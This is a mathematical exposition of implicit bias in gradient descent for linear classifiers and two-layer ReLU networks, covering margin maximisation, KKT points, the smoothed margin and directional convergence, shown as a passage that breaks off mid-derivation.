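# Implicit bias in two-layer neural networks: convergence in direction and margin maximisation

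## From linear classifiers to two-layer networks

Implicit bias is the tendency of a training method to reach one kind of solution when many solutions fit the training data equally well. Neural networks usually have far more parameters than training examples, so many parameter settings classify the whole training set correctly but can classify new inputs differently. The training objective does not distinguish between these settings, so the one that training reaches depends on the method and the path it follows.

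The implicit bias of gradient descent on linear classifiers has been fully understood since 2017. Gradient descent converges in direction to the maximum-margin separator, the one that leaves the widest gap to the nearest training example. For two-layer networks, which put a non-linear function between two layers of weights, it is only partly understood. Several statements that are equivalent in the linear case are no longer equivalent for these networks, and some of them are false.

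### Why the weights grow without limit

Take n training examples, each an input vector x_i with a label y_i equal to +1 or −1. A model with parameters θ computes a number f(x), and the sign of that number is the predicted class. The margin of an example is q_i = y_i f(x_i), which is positive exactly when the prediction is correct. Training lowers the total loss

ℒ(θ) = Σ_i ℓ(q_i),

where ℓ(q) = e^(−q) for the exponential loss and ℓ(q) = log(1 + e^(−q)) for the logistic loss, the usual choice in practice. The two are nearly equal once q is large, and most theorems cover both. Neither ever reaches zero at a finite margin.

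Gradient descent repeats the step θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇ℒ(θ(t)) with step size η. Much of the theory instead studies gradient flow, the continuous path that gradient descent approaches as η → 0.

Let the model be linear, f(x) = w·x, and let the data be linearly separable, so that some vector w* gives every example a positive margin. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) show in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the gradient is then nonzero at every finite w. The product w*·∇ℒ(w) equals Σ_i ℓ′(q_i) y_i w*·x_i, and every term of that sum is negative because ℓ is strictly decreasing. But gradient descent with a small enough step drives the gradient to zero, so w must go to infinity, with all margins growing and the loss tending to zero.

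Therefore w itself does not converge. Its direction w/‖w‖ may still converge, and the direction alone determines the predicted classes, because multiplying w by a positive number does not change them.

### The linear theorem

Soudry and colleagues proved that on any linearly separable dataset, from any starting point and with a small enough fixed step,

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. That vector is the solution of the hard-margin support vector machine, a classical method that maximises the margin explicitly. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset and grows no faster than log log t in the degenerate ones. Either way it is negligible next to log t, so w/‖w‖ tends to ŵ/‖ŵ‖.

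The informal reason is the exponential tail of the loss. Suppose that the direction converges to some w∞, and write w(t) ≈ g(t) w∞ with g(t) growing. Under the exponential loss, example i contributes y_i x_i to the negative gradient, multiplied by roughly exp(−g(t) y_i w∞·x_i). When g = 10, an example with margin 1 under w∞ has weight e^(−10) and an example with margin 2 has weight e^(−20). The ratio is about 22,000, and it keeps growing. Late in training, the gradient is therefore almost entirely a sum over the examples with the smallest margin, the support vectors. Because w grows without limit, these late gradients outweigh the starting point and all earlier updates, so w∞ must be a combination of support vectors with non-negative coefficients. When rescaled so that the smallest margin is 1, w∞ meets the optimality conditions of the support vector machine.

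The same sketch also explains the logarithm. When the parameter vector is ŵ log t, a support vector has margin log t, so its weight in the gradient is e^(−log t) = 1/t, which is also the rate at which log t grows. The sketch does not prove that a limiting direction exists, which is the hard part. For linear models, Soudry and colleagues prove this by bounding ρ(t) directly.

The direction w/‖w‖ converges very slowly. Its distance from its limit is O(1/log t) for almost every dataset and O(log log t / log t) in general, while the loss falls like 1/t. If the distance is proportional to 1/log t, halving it requires squaring the number of steps. A distance of 0.1 after a thousand steps becomes 0.05 after a million and 0.025 after a trillion.

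*Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* (Bao, 2026) gives a short derivation of the two underlying rates for gradient flow. Let the inputs have length at most 1, and let γ be the largest margin that a unit vector can reach. The gradient norm then lies between γℒ and ℒ. The loss falls at rate ‖∇ℒ‖² along the flow, so 1/ℒ grows at a rate between γ² and 1, and the loss shrinks like 1/t. No margin can exceed ‖w‖, so a loss that small requires a norm of order log t. Bao's new result is that w roughly aligns with ŵ much earlier than the asymptotic rate implies, although the guarantee typically extends only to a cosine of about √γ.

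Slow growth of the norm also has a visible side effect. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on the CIFAR-10 images and followed it from epoch 50 to epoch 4,000. The loss on held-out images rose from 0.52 to 1.18, which looks like overfitting, yet the error rate on the same images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. In the linear theory both happen together: a growing norm makes each remaining mistake more costly even as the direction improves. (The network itself is outside the theorem, so this is an analogy with numbers attached.)

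### Two points in the plane

A small dataset makes all of this concrete, and it will serve again for networks. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, use two inputs,

x₁ = (1, 1/4) and x₂ = (−1, 1/4),

both with label +1. The two vectors point in nearly opposite directions, about 152 degrees apart, and a linear classifier must give both a positive value.

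For a unit vector (a, b), the two margins are b/4 + a and b/4 − a. The smaller is b/4 − |a|, which is largest at a = 0, b = 1, so the maximum-margin direction is (0, 1), with margin 1/4. Scaling this vector until both margins equal 1 gives ŵ = (0, 4) = 8x₁ + 8x₂, so both points are support vectors with equal coefficients.

Gradient flow on the exponential loss has an exact solution here. If w starts at the origin, it stays on the vertical axis and equals (0, 4 log(1 + t/8)), which agrees with ŵ log t. If it starts elsewhere, its horizontal component decays roughly as t^(−16), so on this dataset the direction converges far faster than 1/log t. This happens because the dataset's symmetry makes the remainder ρ(t) line up with ŵ. In an asymmetric dataset, ρ(t) generally tends to a vector in a different direction and becomes negligible only because log t grows.

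### Adding a hidden layer

A two-layer network computes

f(x) = Σ_j v_j σ(w_j·x).

Each term is a neuron, with a vector of hidden weights w_j, an output weight v_j and an activation function σ. Three activations recur in the literature:

- ReLU, σ(z) = max{0, z};
- leaky ReLU, σ(z) = max{z, αz} for a fixed α between 0 and 1;
- squared ReLU, σ(z) = max{0, z}².

A ReLU neuron is active on an example x_i when w_j·x_i is positive. When w_j·x_i is negative, the neuron outputs zero and the example contributes nothing to the gradient with respect to w_j.

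Soudry and colleagues already covered the case where only one layer is trained, the loss tends to zero, and after some time no neuron switches between active and inactive on any training example. The network is then linear in the trained weights, so the theorem for linear classifiers applies to them unchanged. This argument fails when both layers are trained, because each output then contains products of trained weights.

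Homogeneity carries over from linear classifiers to two-layer networks. A network is homogeneous of degree L if multiplying all its parameters by c > 0 multiplies its output by c^L. With ReLU or leaky ReLU, L = 2 if both layers are trained, because each layer contributes one factor of c, and L = 1 if only the hidden layer is trained. Squared ReLU with both layers trained would have L = 3, but *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks* (Chizat and Bach, 2020) fixes the output weights at ±1, which makes L = 2. The predicted classes of a homogeneous network depend only on the direction of θ, so the natural measure of quality is the normalised margin, the smallest q_i divided by ‖θ‖^L, which doesn't change when θ is rescaled.

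Homogeneity also explains why the parameters diverge. Differentiating q_i(cθ) = c^L q_i(θ) at c = 1 gives θ·∇q_i = L q_i. Under the exponential loss it follows that

−θ·∇ℒ = L Σ_i e^(−q_i) q_i,

which is positive whenever every margin is positive. A network that classifies all its training examples correctly thus has no resting point at any finite θ, and gradient flow carries it outwards for ever.

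Before that stage, training can stall, for instance if every neuron is inactive on some example. The theorems therefore start from a time when the loss is already below ℓ(0), which is 1 for the exponential loss and log 2 for the logistic loss. When the summed loss is below ℓ(0), the loss on each example is too, so every margin is positive. Papers that average the loss over the n examples use the threshold ℓ(0)/n instead.

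ReLU and leaky ReLU have no derivative at zero, so the Clarke subdifferential, written ∂, replaces the gradient there. At a given point, it is the set of all limits of gradients at points approaching the given one where the gradient exists, together with all weighted averages of those limits. At zero, this set is [0, 1] for ReLU and [α, 1] for leaky ReLU. Where a function is continuously differentiable, as squared ReLU is everywhere, the set contains only the ordinary gradient. Gradient flow then means a path whose velocity lies in −∂ℒ(θ) at almost every time.

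### The margin problem and its KKT conditions

The network counterpart of the support vector machine is the margin problem:

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to q_i(θ) ≥ 1 for every training example.

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, show that minimising the norm of the parameters θ, subject to yᵢf(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example, is equivalent to maximising the normalised margin. If the network is homogeneous of degree L in its parameters and a direction has normalised margin m > 0, the shortest vector along it that satisfies the constraints has length m^(−1/L), so shorter solutions have larger normalised margins. On the two-point dataset with a linear model, where L = 1, a margin of 1/4 corresponds to a length of 4.

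The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions are the first-order test for a solution, an extension of Lagrange multipliers to inequality constraints. A point θ that satisfies the constraints is a KKT point if there are multipliers λ_i ≥ 0 and vectors h_i in ∂q_i(θ) with

θ = Σ_i λ_i h_i, and λ_i = 0 whenever q_i > 1.

For a two-layer ReLU network with both layers trained, this splits into two equations per neuron:

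w_j = v_j Σ_i λ_i y_i s_ij x_i and v_j = Σ_i λ_i y_i σ(w_j·x_i).

Here s_ij is 1 if neuron j is active on example i, 0 if w_j·x_i is negative, and some number in [0, 1] if w_j·x_i is zero. Each hidden weight vector w_j is again a combination of support vectors, but only of those with w_j·x_i ≥ 0. Taking the inner product of the first equation with w_j and substituting the second gives ‖w_j‖² = v_j², so at any KKT point each neuron's input and output weights have equal norm.

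For a linear model the KKT conditions settle the matter. Suppose ŵ satisfies them and u is any other vector that meets the constraints. Then

ŵ·u = Σ_i λ_i y_i x_i·u ≥ Σ_i λ_i = Σ_i λ_i y_i x_i·ŵ = ‖ŵ‖²,

and so u is at least as long as ŵ. The argument works because the vectors y_i x_i that make up ŵ are the same ones that measure the margins of u. In a network the vectors h_i depend on θ. They describe how the margins respond to small changes around one parameter setting, and reveal little about a distant setting in which other neurons are active. What a KKT point does guarantee, as Lyu and Li show, is the largest margin for the linear model obtained by linearising the network at that same point.

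The constraints of the network problem do not define a convex set. On the two-point dataset, a network can have one neuron with w = (1, 0) and another with w = (−1, 0), both with output weight 1. Each neuron is active on one point, and both margins equal 1. Swapping the two neurons gives another setting that satisfies the constraints. The average of the two settings has w = 0 in both neurons, so the network outputs zero everywhere and violates the constraints.

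A simpler problem with the two equations above is that a neuron with w_j = 0 and v_j = 0 satisfies them automatically, even if using it would reduce the norm of θ. Every optimum of the margin problem is a KKT point, but some KKT points are not optima. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, compares a KKT point to a point of zero gradient in ordinary minimisation, which may or may not be a minimum.

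### Five claims that need separate proofs

"Gradient descent maximises the margin" can thus mean several things for a two-layer network. It helps to arrange them as a ladder.

1. **Limit points are stationary.** Any direction to which the path keeps returning, arbitrarily closely and arbitrarily late, is the direction of a KKT point. Lyu and Li proved this for homogeneous networks in general.
2. **The direction converges.** The path θ/‖θ‖ has a single limit, and does not circle for ever among many stationary directions. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, proved it for networks built from definable functions, a class that rules out endless oscillation and includes all three activations above.
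3. **The limit is a local optimum.** No nearby direction has a larger normalised margin. For ReLU networks this is false in general, as Vardi, Shamir and Srebro found.
4. **The limit is a global optimum.** No direction at all does better. Chizat and Bach proved a version for infinitely wide networks, on the assumption that the training path converges.
5. **The learned function is known.** One can write down the classifier that training produces, or at least its decision boundary.

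Researchers can sometimes identify the final classifier without first showing that the parameters solve the margin problem. For networks with several linear layers and no activation, Ji and Telgarsky showed that the final classifier is the maximum-margin separator. Vardi and colleagues used a separate argument to show that the parameters also solve the margin problem.

Two recent papers use different methods to determine the function that a very small network learns. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) study two ReLU neurons with biases and fixed output weights, trained on the inputs −1 and 1 with opposite labels. They enumerate the KKT points and find that all of them share one direction, so knowing that training converges to a KKT point is enough to determine the classifier, which is a multiple of f(x) = x between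 the two inputs. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) instead follows gradient descent step by step on three points that no line through the origin can separate. Under conditions on the starting point and step size, the path enters a region where the pattern of active neurons stays fixed, and the proof gives the limiting direction and the exact constant in the decay of the loss, ℒ ≈ 5/(ηt). Enumeration soon becomes impractical as the number of neurons and examples grows, and tracking the path of gradient descent requires data simple enough to control it.

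## The smoothed margin and why limit points are stationary

For linear models, Soudry and colleagues derived a formula for w(t) up to a small remainder. Nobody has such a formula for a general network with two trained layers. Lyu and Li found a quantity, the smoothed margin, that never decreases along the path and is bounded above, and they used it to prove that limit points are stationary.

### What the theorem assumes and concludes

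The theorem covers gradient flow under four conditions:

- for each input, the output is a locally Lipschitz function of the parameters (within a small region it changes by at most a constant times the change in θ) and obeys a chain rule;
- the network is homogeneous of some degree L > 0;
- the loss is exponential or has a similar tail, as the logistic loss does;
- at some time t₀ the summed exponential loss is below 1.

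The chain rule says that as θ moves, the output changes at the rate h·dθ/dt for every h in its Clarke subdifferential, at almost every time. This is ordinary calculus for a differentiable function, but it can fail for a function with kinks, and then the loss need not fall at the rate ‖dθ/dt‖² that the proof uses. Davis and colleagues showed in 2020 that networks built from definable pieces, including ReLU, obey the rule.

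The fourth condition is the loss threshold from the previous section, with log 2 ≈ 0.69 in place of 1 for the logistic loss. Vardi and colleagues restate the theorem with a threshold of 1 for both losses, which is too loose for the logistic loss. A single example with logistic loss 0.9 has margin −0.38, so the network misclassifies it. The theorem does not show that training ever reaches t₀. It places no restriction on the network's width or initialization.

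The smoothed margin is

γ̃ = log(1/ℒ) / ‖θ‖^L.

It stays close to the normalised margin because a sum of n exponentials lies between its largest term and n times that term. With q_min for the smallest margin, e^(−q_min) ≤ ℒ ≤ n e^(−q_min), and therefore

q_min/‖θ‖^L − (log n)/‖θ‖^L ≤ γ̃ ≤ q_min/‖θ‖^L.

For other losses, the numerator is the margin at which a single example's loss would equal the total loss ℒ. For the logistic loss, this margin is −log(e^ℒ − 1), which is positive exactly when ℒ < log 2.

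Lyu and Li prove that γ̃ never decreases after t₀ and strictly increases whenever the direction of θ is changing. The loss tends to zero and the norm to infinity, so the gap between the two margins, which is at most (log n)/‖θ‖^L, tends to zero and both converge to the same value. Every limit point of the direction, suitably rescaled, is a KKT point of the margin problem.

The normalised margin can fall for a while. It depends only on the worst-classified example, and a change in the weights that lowers the total loss may still reduce that example's normalised margin. With a single training example, the normalised margin equals the smoothed margin, so it cannot fall either.

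### The key inequality

Let ρ = ‖θ‖ be the length of the parameter vector and θ̂ = θ/ρ its direction. The three-step derivation below is for the exponential loss.

First, the length. The identity θ·∇q_i = L q_i from the previous section, known as Euler's identity, gives

½ dρ²/dt = θ·dθ/dt = Lν, where ν = Σ_i e^(−q_i) q_i.

Every q_i is at least q_min, which is at least log(1/ℒ). So ν ≥ ℒ log(1/ℒ), which is positive because ℒ < 1. The parameter vector therefore keeps getting longer after t₀.

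Second, the velocity. Split dθ/dt into a radial part along θ, which changes only the length, and a tangential part perpendicular to θ, which changes only the direction. Their sizes are dρ/dt = Lν/ρ and ρ‖dθ̂/dt‖. Along gradient flow the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared speed, so by Pythagoras

−dℒ/dt = (dρ/dt)² + ρ²‖dθ̂/dt‖².

Third, the smoothed margin. Since log γ̃ = log log(1/ℒ) − L log ρ, its rate of change is

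d log γ̃/dt = (−dℒ/dt) / (ℒ log(1/ℒ)) − L d log ρ/dt.

Replacing ℒ log(1/ℒ) by the larger number ν can only shrink the first term. Now insert the split. The radial part contributes (dρ/dt)²/ν = L d log ρ/dt, which cancels the last term exactly. Only the tangential part ρ²‖dθ̂/dt‖²/ν remains, and it cannot be negative. Because d log ρ/dt = Lν/ρ², dividing through by d log ρ/dt gives

d log γ̃ / d log ρ ≥ L ‖dθ̂/d log ρ‖².

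Radial motion lowers the loss at least fast enough to offset the growth of the parameter norm in the denominator of γ̃, and any change in direction along the flow raises the smoothed margin further. Measuring time by log ρ instead of t also removes the extreme slowness of late training from the formula.

### The calculation on two points

Take the dataset from the previous section, x₁ = (1, 1/4) and x₂ = (−1, 1/4), both labelled +1, and a single ReLU neuron with w = (0, b) and v = b, where b > 0. It is active on both points, and both margins are b²/4. The loss is 2e^(−b²/4) and the squared norm is 2b², so

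γ̃ = (b²/4 − log 2) / (2b²) = 1/8 − (log 2)/(2b²).

This is about 0.103 at b = 4 and 0.122 at b = 10. The normalised margin is 1/8 throughout, because the direction never changes. The increase in γ̃ comes entirely from the log 2 term, which matters less as the norm grows. (The theorem starts to apply at b ≈ 1.67, where the loss drops below 1 and γ̃ passes through zero.)

When the layers start with different norms, the direction of the parameter vector changes during training. Let w = (0, 4) and v = 2, which gives margins of 2 and a squared parameter norm of 20. Gradient flow keeps ‖w‖² − v² fixed at 12, so the relative difference between the layers shrinks as both grow. By the time the margins reach 10, the squared norm is about 80.9. The normalised margin has risen from 0.100 to 0.124 and the smoothed margin from 0.065 to 0.115, and both tend to 1/8.

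### From slow turning to KKT points

Let φ be the angle between θ and its velocity, which is the negative gradient wherever the gradient exists. The ratio of tangential to radial speed is tan φ, and it equals ‖dθ̂/d log ρ‖. The key inequality therefore bounds the angle:

d log γ̃ / d log ρ ≥ L tan²φ.

The smoothed margin can't exceed the largest normalised margin that the network can reach, so log γ̃ has only a finite amount left to rise, while log ρ grows without limit. If φ stayed away from zero, log γ̃ would have to grow without limit too. More precisely, between any two times t₁ < t₂ after t₀ there is a moment when

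tan²φ ≤ (1/L) · log(γ̃(t₂)/γ̃(t₁)) / log(ρ(t₂)/ρ(t₁)).

At such a moment θ is nearly a KKT point. We rescale θ so that its smallest margin is 1 and give each example a multiplier λ_i proportional to e^(−q_i), its weight in the gradient. With the right constant of proportionality, the sum Σ_i λ_i h_i points along the velocity and has the same length as the rescaled θ. The two sides of the first KKT equation, θ = Σ_i λ_i h_i, then differ only by an amount proportional to √(1 − cos φ).

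The second condition requires examples with margins above 1 to have zero multipliers, but here their multipliers are small rather than zero. Suppose an example's margin, before rescaling, exceeds the smallest by s. Its weight is then e^(−s) times that of the example with the smallest margin, and s e^(−s) is at most 1/e. The resulting error is at most a constant divided by log(1/ℒ), so it vanishes as the loss tends to zero.

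Lyu and Li also state this for finite times. The flow reaches a point with error ε in the first condition and δ in the second by the time log ρ has reached order log(1/δ) and then increased by a further amount of order 1/ε². This guarantee is weak because log ρ grows slowly. In the example with unequal layers, the angle starts at about 37 degrees. Even given that γ̃ stays below 1/8 there, the inequality guarantees an angle below 10 degrees only once the norm has grown about 34,000-fold. On the actual path, the angle falls below 10 degrees before the norm has doubled.

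To show that a limit point is a KKT point, the proof needs approximate KKT points arbitrarily close to it, and the moments of slow turning might all occur when the direction is far away. Lyu and Li therefore take a late time when the direction is within a small distance ε of the limit point and log γ̃ has at most Lε³ left to rise. By the bound above, tan²φ is at most ε² at some time before log ρ has increased by a further ε. The direction moves no faster than a constant times log ρ, so at that time it is still within a constant times ε of the limit point.

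Repeating this with smaller and smaller ε gives a sequence of approximate KKT points that converges to the (rescaled) limit point. Dutta and colleagues proved in 2013 that such a limit is an exact KKT point if it satisfies the regularity condition that some direction raises every active constraint at once. The direction θ itself does this, because homogeneity gives θ·h_i = L q_i = L > 0 whenever q_i = 1. The same condition ensures that every optimum of the margin problem is a KKT point.

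This argument applies to each limit point separately, so it does not show that there is only one. Ji and Telgarsky later proved uniqueness for definable networks, again using the smoothed margin.

Kinks don't invalidate the proof, but they change the form of the KKT equations. In *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data*, the limit has a bias of zero, where the margin of the middle example is not differentiable. The margin's Clarke subdifferential there is the whole segment between two vectors, and the limit satisfies the KKT conditions in this non-smooth form.

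Lyu and Li also extended the theorem from gradient flow to gradient descent on smooth networks. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) extends the limit-point result to steepest descent flow in any norm, which includes gradient flow as the Euclidean case. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) analyses both optimisers using a similar soft margin, whose error is again of order (log n)/‖θ‖^L.

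### A support vector machine in the network's own features

A KKT point has the largest margin for the network linearised at that point. Equivalently, if the feature vector for x is the gradient of the output f(x) with respect to the parameters, evaluated at the limit direction, then the limit direction is the maximum-margin separator for these features.

On the two-point data, the single neuron's KKT point is w = (0, 2), v = 2, where both margins are 1 and both multipliers are 2. The gradient of f is v x_i with respect to w and w·x_i with respect to v, so the feature vectors are (2, 1/2, 1/2) for x₁ and (−2, 1/2, 1/2) for x₂. The shortest vector whose inner product with each feature vector is at least 1 is their sum, (0, 1, 1). The parameter vector (0, 2, 2) points in the same direction and is L = 2 times as long.

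These features resemble those of the neural tangent kernel, a standard tool for very wide networks. That theory usually takes the gradients at the start of training, so its features are known in advance. Here the features depend on where training ends, so the result cannot predict the limit. It also does not rule out a limit in which a neuron has zero weights, because all of that neuron's entries in the feature vectors are then zero.

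### How fast the loss falls and the norm grows

Monotonicity also gives the rates. The loss falls at least as fast as the square of the radial speed Lν/ρ. Because γ̃ never drops below its value at t₀, the norm is at most (log(1/ℒ)/γ̃(t₀))^(1/L). For L = 2, combining the two yields

d(1/ℒ)/dt ≥ 4 γ̃(t₀) log(1/ℒ),

and so 1/ℒ grows at least like t log t. An upper bound on the gradient gives the same order from the other side. For general L, Lyu and Li obtain a loss of exact order 1/(t (log t)^(2−2/L)) and a norm of exact order (log t)^(1/L).

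| | Loss | Norm of θ | Margins q_i of support vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, L = 1 | 1/t | log t | log t |
| Both layers trained, L = 2 | 1/(t log t) | √(log t) | log t |

The balanced neuron on two points follows these rates with explicit constants. Its margin u = b²/4 satisfies du/dt = u e^(−u), so for large t the loss is close to 2/(t log t) and the norm is close to √(8 log t). It takes about three billion units of time for b to grow from 4 to 10. Over that time the loss falls from 0.037 to 3 × 10^(−11), and the smoothed margin rises by less than a fifth.

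### Training long past perfect accuracy

Lyu and Li tested how far the margin keeps growing on MNIST. They trained a four-layer convolutional ReLU network on random batches of 100 images, with biases only in the first layer, which makes the network homogeneous. They divided the margin by the product of the four layer norms instead of by ‖θ‖^L, and they prove a similar monotonicity result for this variant.

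At a constant learning rate of 0.01, the network fitted the training set after about 100 epochs (passes through the data). The normalised margin kept growing afterwards, but it was only about 1.8 × 10^(−4) after 10,000 epochs. They then made the learning rate inversely proportional to the current loss, with a further factor that they adjusted after every epoch. This compensates for the shrinking gradient, and training went much further:

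| Epochs | Training loss | Normalised margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 10^(−10) | 5.65 × 10^(−5) | 99.3% |
| 75 | 10^(−15) | 9.50 × 10^(−5) | 99.3% |
| 107 | 10^(−20) | 1.30 × 10^(−4) | 99.3% |
| 935 | 10^(−120) | 4.61 × 10^(−4) | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | 10^(−882) | 1.18 × 10^(−3) | 99.1% |

Training accuracy was 100% in every row. A loss of 10^(−882) is too small for ordinary floating-point numbers, so Lyu and Li stored its logarithm and computed gradients of a rescaled loss. The margin grew 21-fold, as the theory would suggest, although the theorem does not cover random batches or finite steps on a ReLU network.

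Test accuracy on this dataset did not improve with the larger margin, but robustness to deliberate perturbations did. When Lyu and Li searched for the smallest change to each image that would make the network misclassify it, the last network withstood larger changes than the first, on both training and test images. The gain over the intermediate networks was less consistent, and for small perturbations of test images all five networks performed almost identically.

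### What an earlier proof had to assume

A few weeks before Lyu and Li, Nacson, Gunasekar and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion for gradient descent in *Lexicographic and Depth-Sensitive Margins in Homogeneous and Non-Homogeneous Deep Models*, but under much stronger assumptions. They assume that the outputs are twice continuously differentiable in the parameters, which excludes ReLU, leaky ReLU and even squared ReLU, whose second derivative jumps at zero. They also assume that the loss tends to zero, and that the direction of θ and each example's share of the total loss converge. Finally, they require the gradients of the support vectors' margins to be linearly independent at the limit, which fails whenever a support vector appears twice in the training set.

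The proof is then close to the informal argument for linear models. Late in training, the gradient becomes a fixed combination of the support vectors' gradients, and θ must end up pointing in the same direction as the steps that produced it. Linear independence ensures the combination does not cancel to zero. Lyu and Li do not need this assumption, because by Euler's identity the inner product of the combination with θ is L times a weighted sum of margins, and monotonicity keeps those margins positive.

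In the earlier paper, Nacson and colleagues define a stationary point using the largest margin that any unit vector can reach, so a unit vector that meets their definition would be a global optimum. Their proof does not establish global optimality, and the statement makes sense only if the definition uses the margin of the limit itself instead.

Nacson and colleagues also study the parameters with the lowest loss at each norm ρ, whether or not gradient descent would find them. In a homogeneous network, the normalised margin of these parameters is within (log n)/ρ^L of the best possible, by the same bound on a sum of exponentials that keeps the smoothed margin close to the normalised margin. As ρ grows, the directions of these minimisers approach the set of global max-margin directions. If several directions tie, the limits are those with the largest second-smallest margin, then the largest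 third-smallest, and so on. If gradient flow ends with a margin below the global maximum, the cause is therefore the path it takes and not the exponential loss.

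## When the direction itself converges

Lyu and Li's theorem applies to every direction that training keeps returning to, but there may be many such directions. Under the theorem alone, the path could drift for ever along a connected set of KKT directions that all have the same normalised margin. The classifier would then never settle, and an input near the decision boundary could keep switching class. Ji and Telgarsky ruled this out in 2020 for networks built from definable functions, though smoothness alone is not enough to rule it out.

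### Finite squared speed, infinite length

Let s = log ρ, and measure the speed of the direction against s. Integrating the key inequality of the previous section gives

∫ ‖dθ̂/ds‖² ds ≤ (1/L) log(a/γ̃(t₀)),

where a is the limit of the smoothed margin. A direction that sweeps out a curve of finite length must converge, but the length is the integral of the speed and not of its square. Because s runs to infinity, the integral of the square can be finite while the length is infinite.

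If a path has speed 1/s from s = 1 onward, the integral of its squared speed is 1, but its length by time s is log s, which grows without limit. Going around a circle of radius 1, the path completes a lap every time s grows by a factor of e^(2π), or about 535, so it never converges even though it keeps slowing down.

### A smooth model that circles for ever

Lyu and Li show that this can happen on a smooth homogeneous function. They adapt the "Mexican hat", which Absil and colleagues used in 2005 as an example of gradient flow that converges to no point. The model has three parameters, θ = (x, y, z), and gives every training example the same margin,

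q(θ) = ρ^L (1 − F).

F depends only on the direction of θ. Let r and ω be the polar coordinates of (x/ρ, y/ρ), so that r = 1 is the equator of the unit sphere. Then F = 0 on the equator, and elsewhere

F = e^(−1/(1−r²)) · [1 − C(r) sin(ω − 1/(1−r²))],

where C(r) lies between 0 and 1 and tends to 1 at the equator. The normalised margin is 1 − F. Its maximum is 1, which it reaches only on the equator, and ridges of high margin spiral outwards towards it.

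Suppose the flow starts at a point where ω = 1/(1−r²), which lies on the side of a ridge. With C(r) = 4r⁴/(4r⁴ + (1−r²)³), the flow preserves this relation exactly. (Lyu and Li print the power 4 instead of 3, which does not quite preserve it. One must also switch C off smoothly near r = 0 to make F smooth there, and start the flow outside that region.) The path moves outwards and r tends to 1, so ω tends to infinity. The direction goes round the sphere infinitely often, and every point of the equator is a limit point.

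The spiral turns at exactly the borderline rate. On this path F = e^(−ω), and near the equator dω/ds ≈ e^(−ω)/L, so e^ω ≈ s/L and the speed is close to 1/s. A lap starting at ρ = e would end near ρ = e^535, or about 10^232, so no numerical experiment could reveal the spiral.

Lyu and Li's theorem applies here, so every limit point of the direction is a KKT point. Every limit point is even a global max-margin direction, yet the direction does not converge. The function has derivatives of every order away from θ = 0, so requiring more smoothness would not guarantee convergence. Convexity does not guarantee it in general either. *On the gradient conjecture at infinity* (Do, Jentzen and Kuckuck, 2026) cites convex functions of two variables, with as many continuous derivatives as one likes, whose uphill flow escapes to infinity without a limiting direction.

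### What definability excludes

The spiral needs a landscape with infinitely many ridges. Definability is a condition that forbids them. An o-minimal structure is a collection of subsets of the spaces ℝ, ℝ², ℝ³ and so on, with these properties:

- it contains the solution set of every polynomial equation;
- finite unions, intersections, complements, Cartesian products and projections of its sets stay in the collection;
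- its subsets of the real line are exactly the finite unions of points and open intervals.

A function is definable if its graph belongs to the structure. The third property implies that the sine function is not definable in any o-minimal structure, because its zeros are infinitely many separate points. The hat function is not definable either, because the term sin(ω − 1/(1−r²)) changes sign infinitely often along any ray from r = 0 to r = 1.

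The graph of ReLU is a union of two half-lines, so ReLU is definable, and leaky ReLU and squared ReLU are definable for similar reasons. Sums, products, compositions, inverses, maxima and minima of definable functions are also definable, so any finite network built from these activations is definable. The loss also involves the exponential function. Wilkie proved in 1996 that some o-minimal structure contains both the polynomials and the exponential, so including the exponential need not allow infinite oscillation. That structure also contains the logarithm, the inverse of the exponential, and therefore the logistic loss. Skip connections and biases are definable too, but Ji and Telgarsky's theorem excludes them because they generally break homogeneity.

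A definable function on an interval is constant or strictly monotone on each of finitely many pieces, so it has a limit, possibly infinite, at each end of the interval. If the training path θ(t) were definable, its direction would have to converge. But the path solves a differential equation, and solutions of definable equations need not be definable. Whether gradient paths can cross a definable set infinitely often is still open in most cases, even for analytic functions. The proof therefore has to rely on the loss landscape alone, without assuming that the path is definable.

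### Paying for length with margin

For paths that stay in a bounded region, the standard tool is the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz inequality. Suppose a definable function f decreases to 0 along its own gradient flow. The inequality supplies a desingularising function Ψ, continuous and increasing with Ψ(0) = 0, such that

Ψ′(f(x)) ‖∇f(x)‖ ≥ 1

wherever f(x) is positive and small. The flow has speed ‖∇f‖, and f falls at rate ‖∇f‖². So Ψ(f) falls at rate Ψ′(f)‖∇f‖², which is at least the speed. Every unit of path length uses up at least one unit of Ψ(f), and only a finite amount is available. For f(x) = x² one can take Ψ(z) = √z, and the bound on the remaining length is then |x|, which is exact.

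*Global convergence of the gradient method for functions definable in o-minimal structures* (Josz, 2023) traces this idea from Łojasiewicz's work on analytic functions in the early 1980s to Kurdyka's extension to definable functions. These results all concern bounded paths, whereas the weights of a classifier go to infinity.

Ji and Telgarsky apply the idea to the direction instead, and pay for length with smoothed margin. Let ζ(t) be the length of the curve that θ̂ has swept out by time t. They prove that for some constant c and some desingularising function Ψ,

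dζ/dt ≤ −c · dΨ(a − γ̃)/dt

at almost every sufficiently late time. Integrating from t₁ onwards shows that the direction can sweep out at most cΨ(a − γ̃(t₁)) more.

The neuron with unequal layers from the previous section, which starts at w = (0, 4) and v = 2, shows the inequality at work. Let δ be the angle between θ and its limiting direction, initially 18.4 degrees. The remaining margin is

a − γ̃ = ¼ sin²δ + (log 2)/ρ²,

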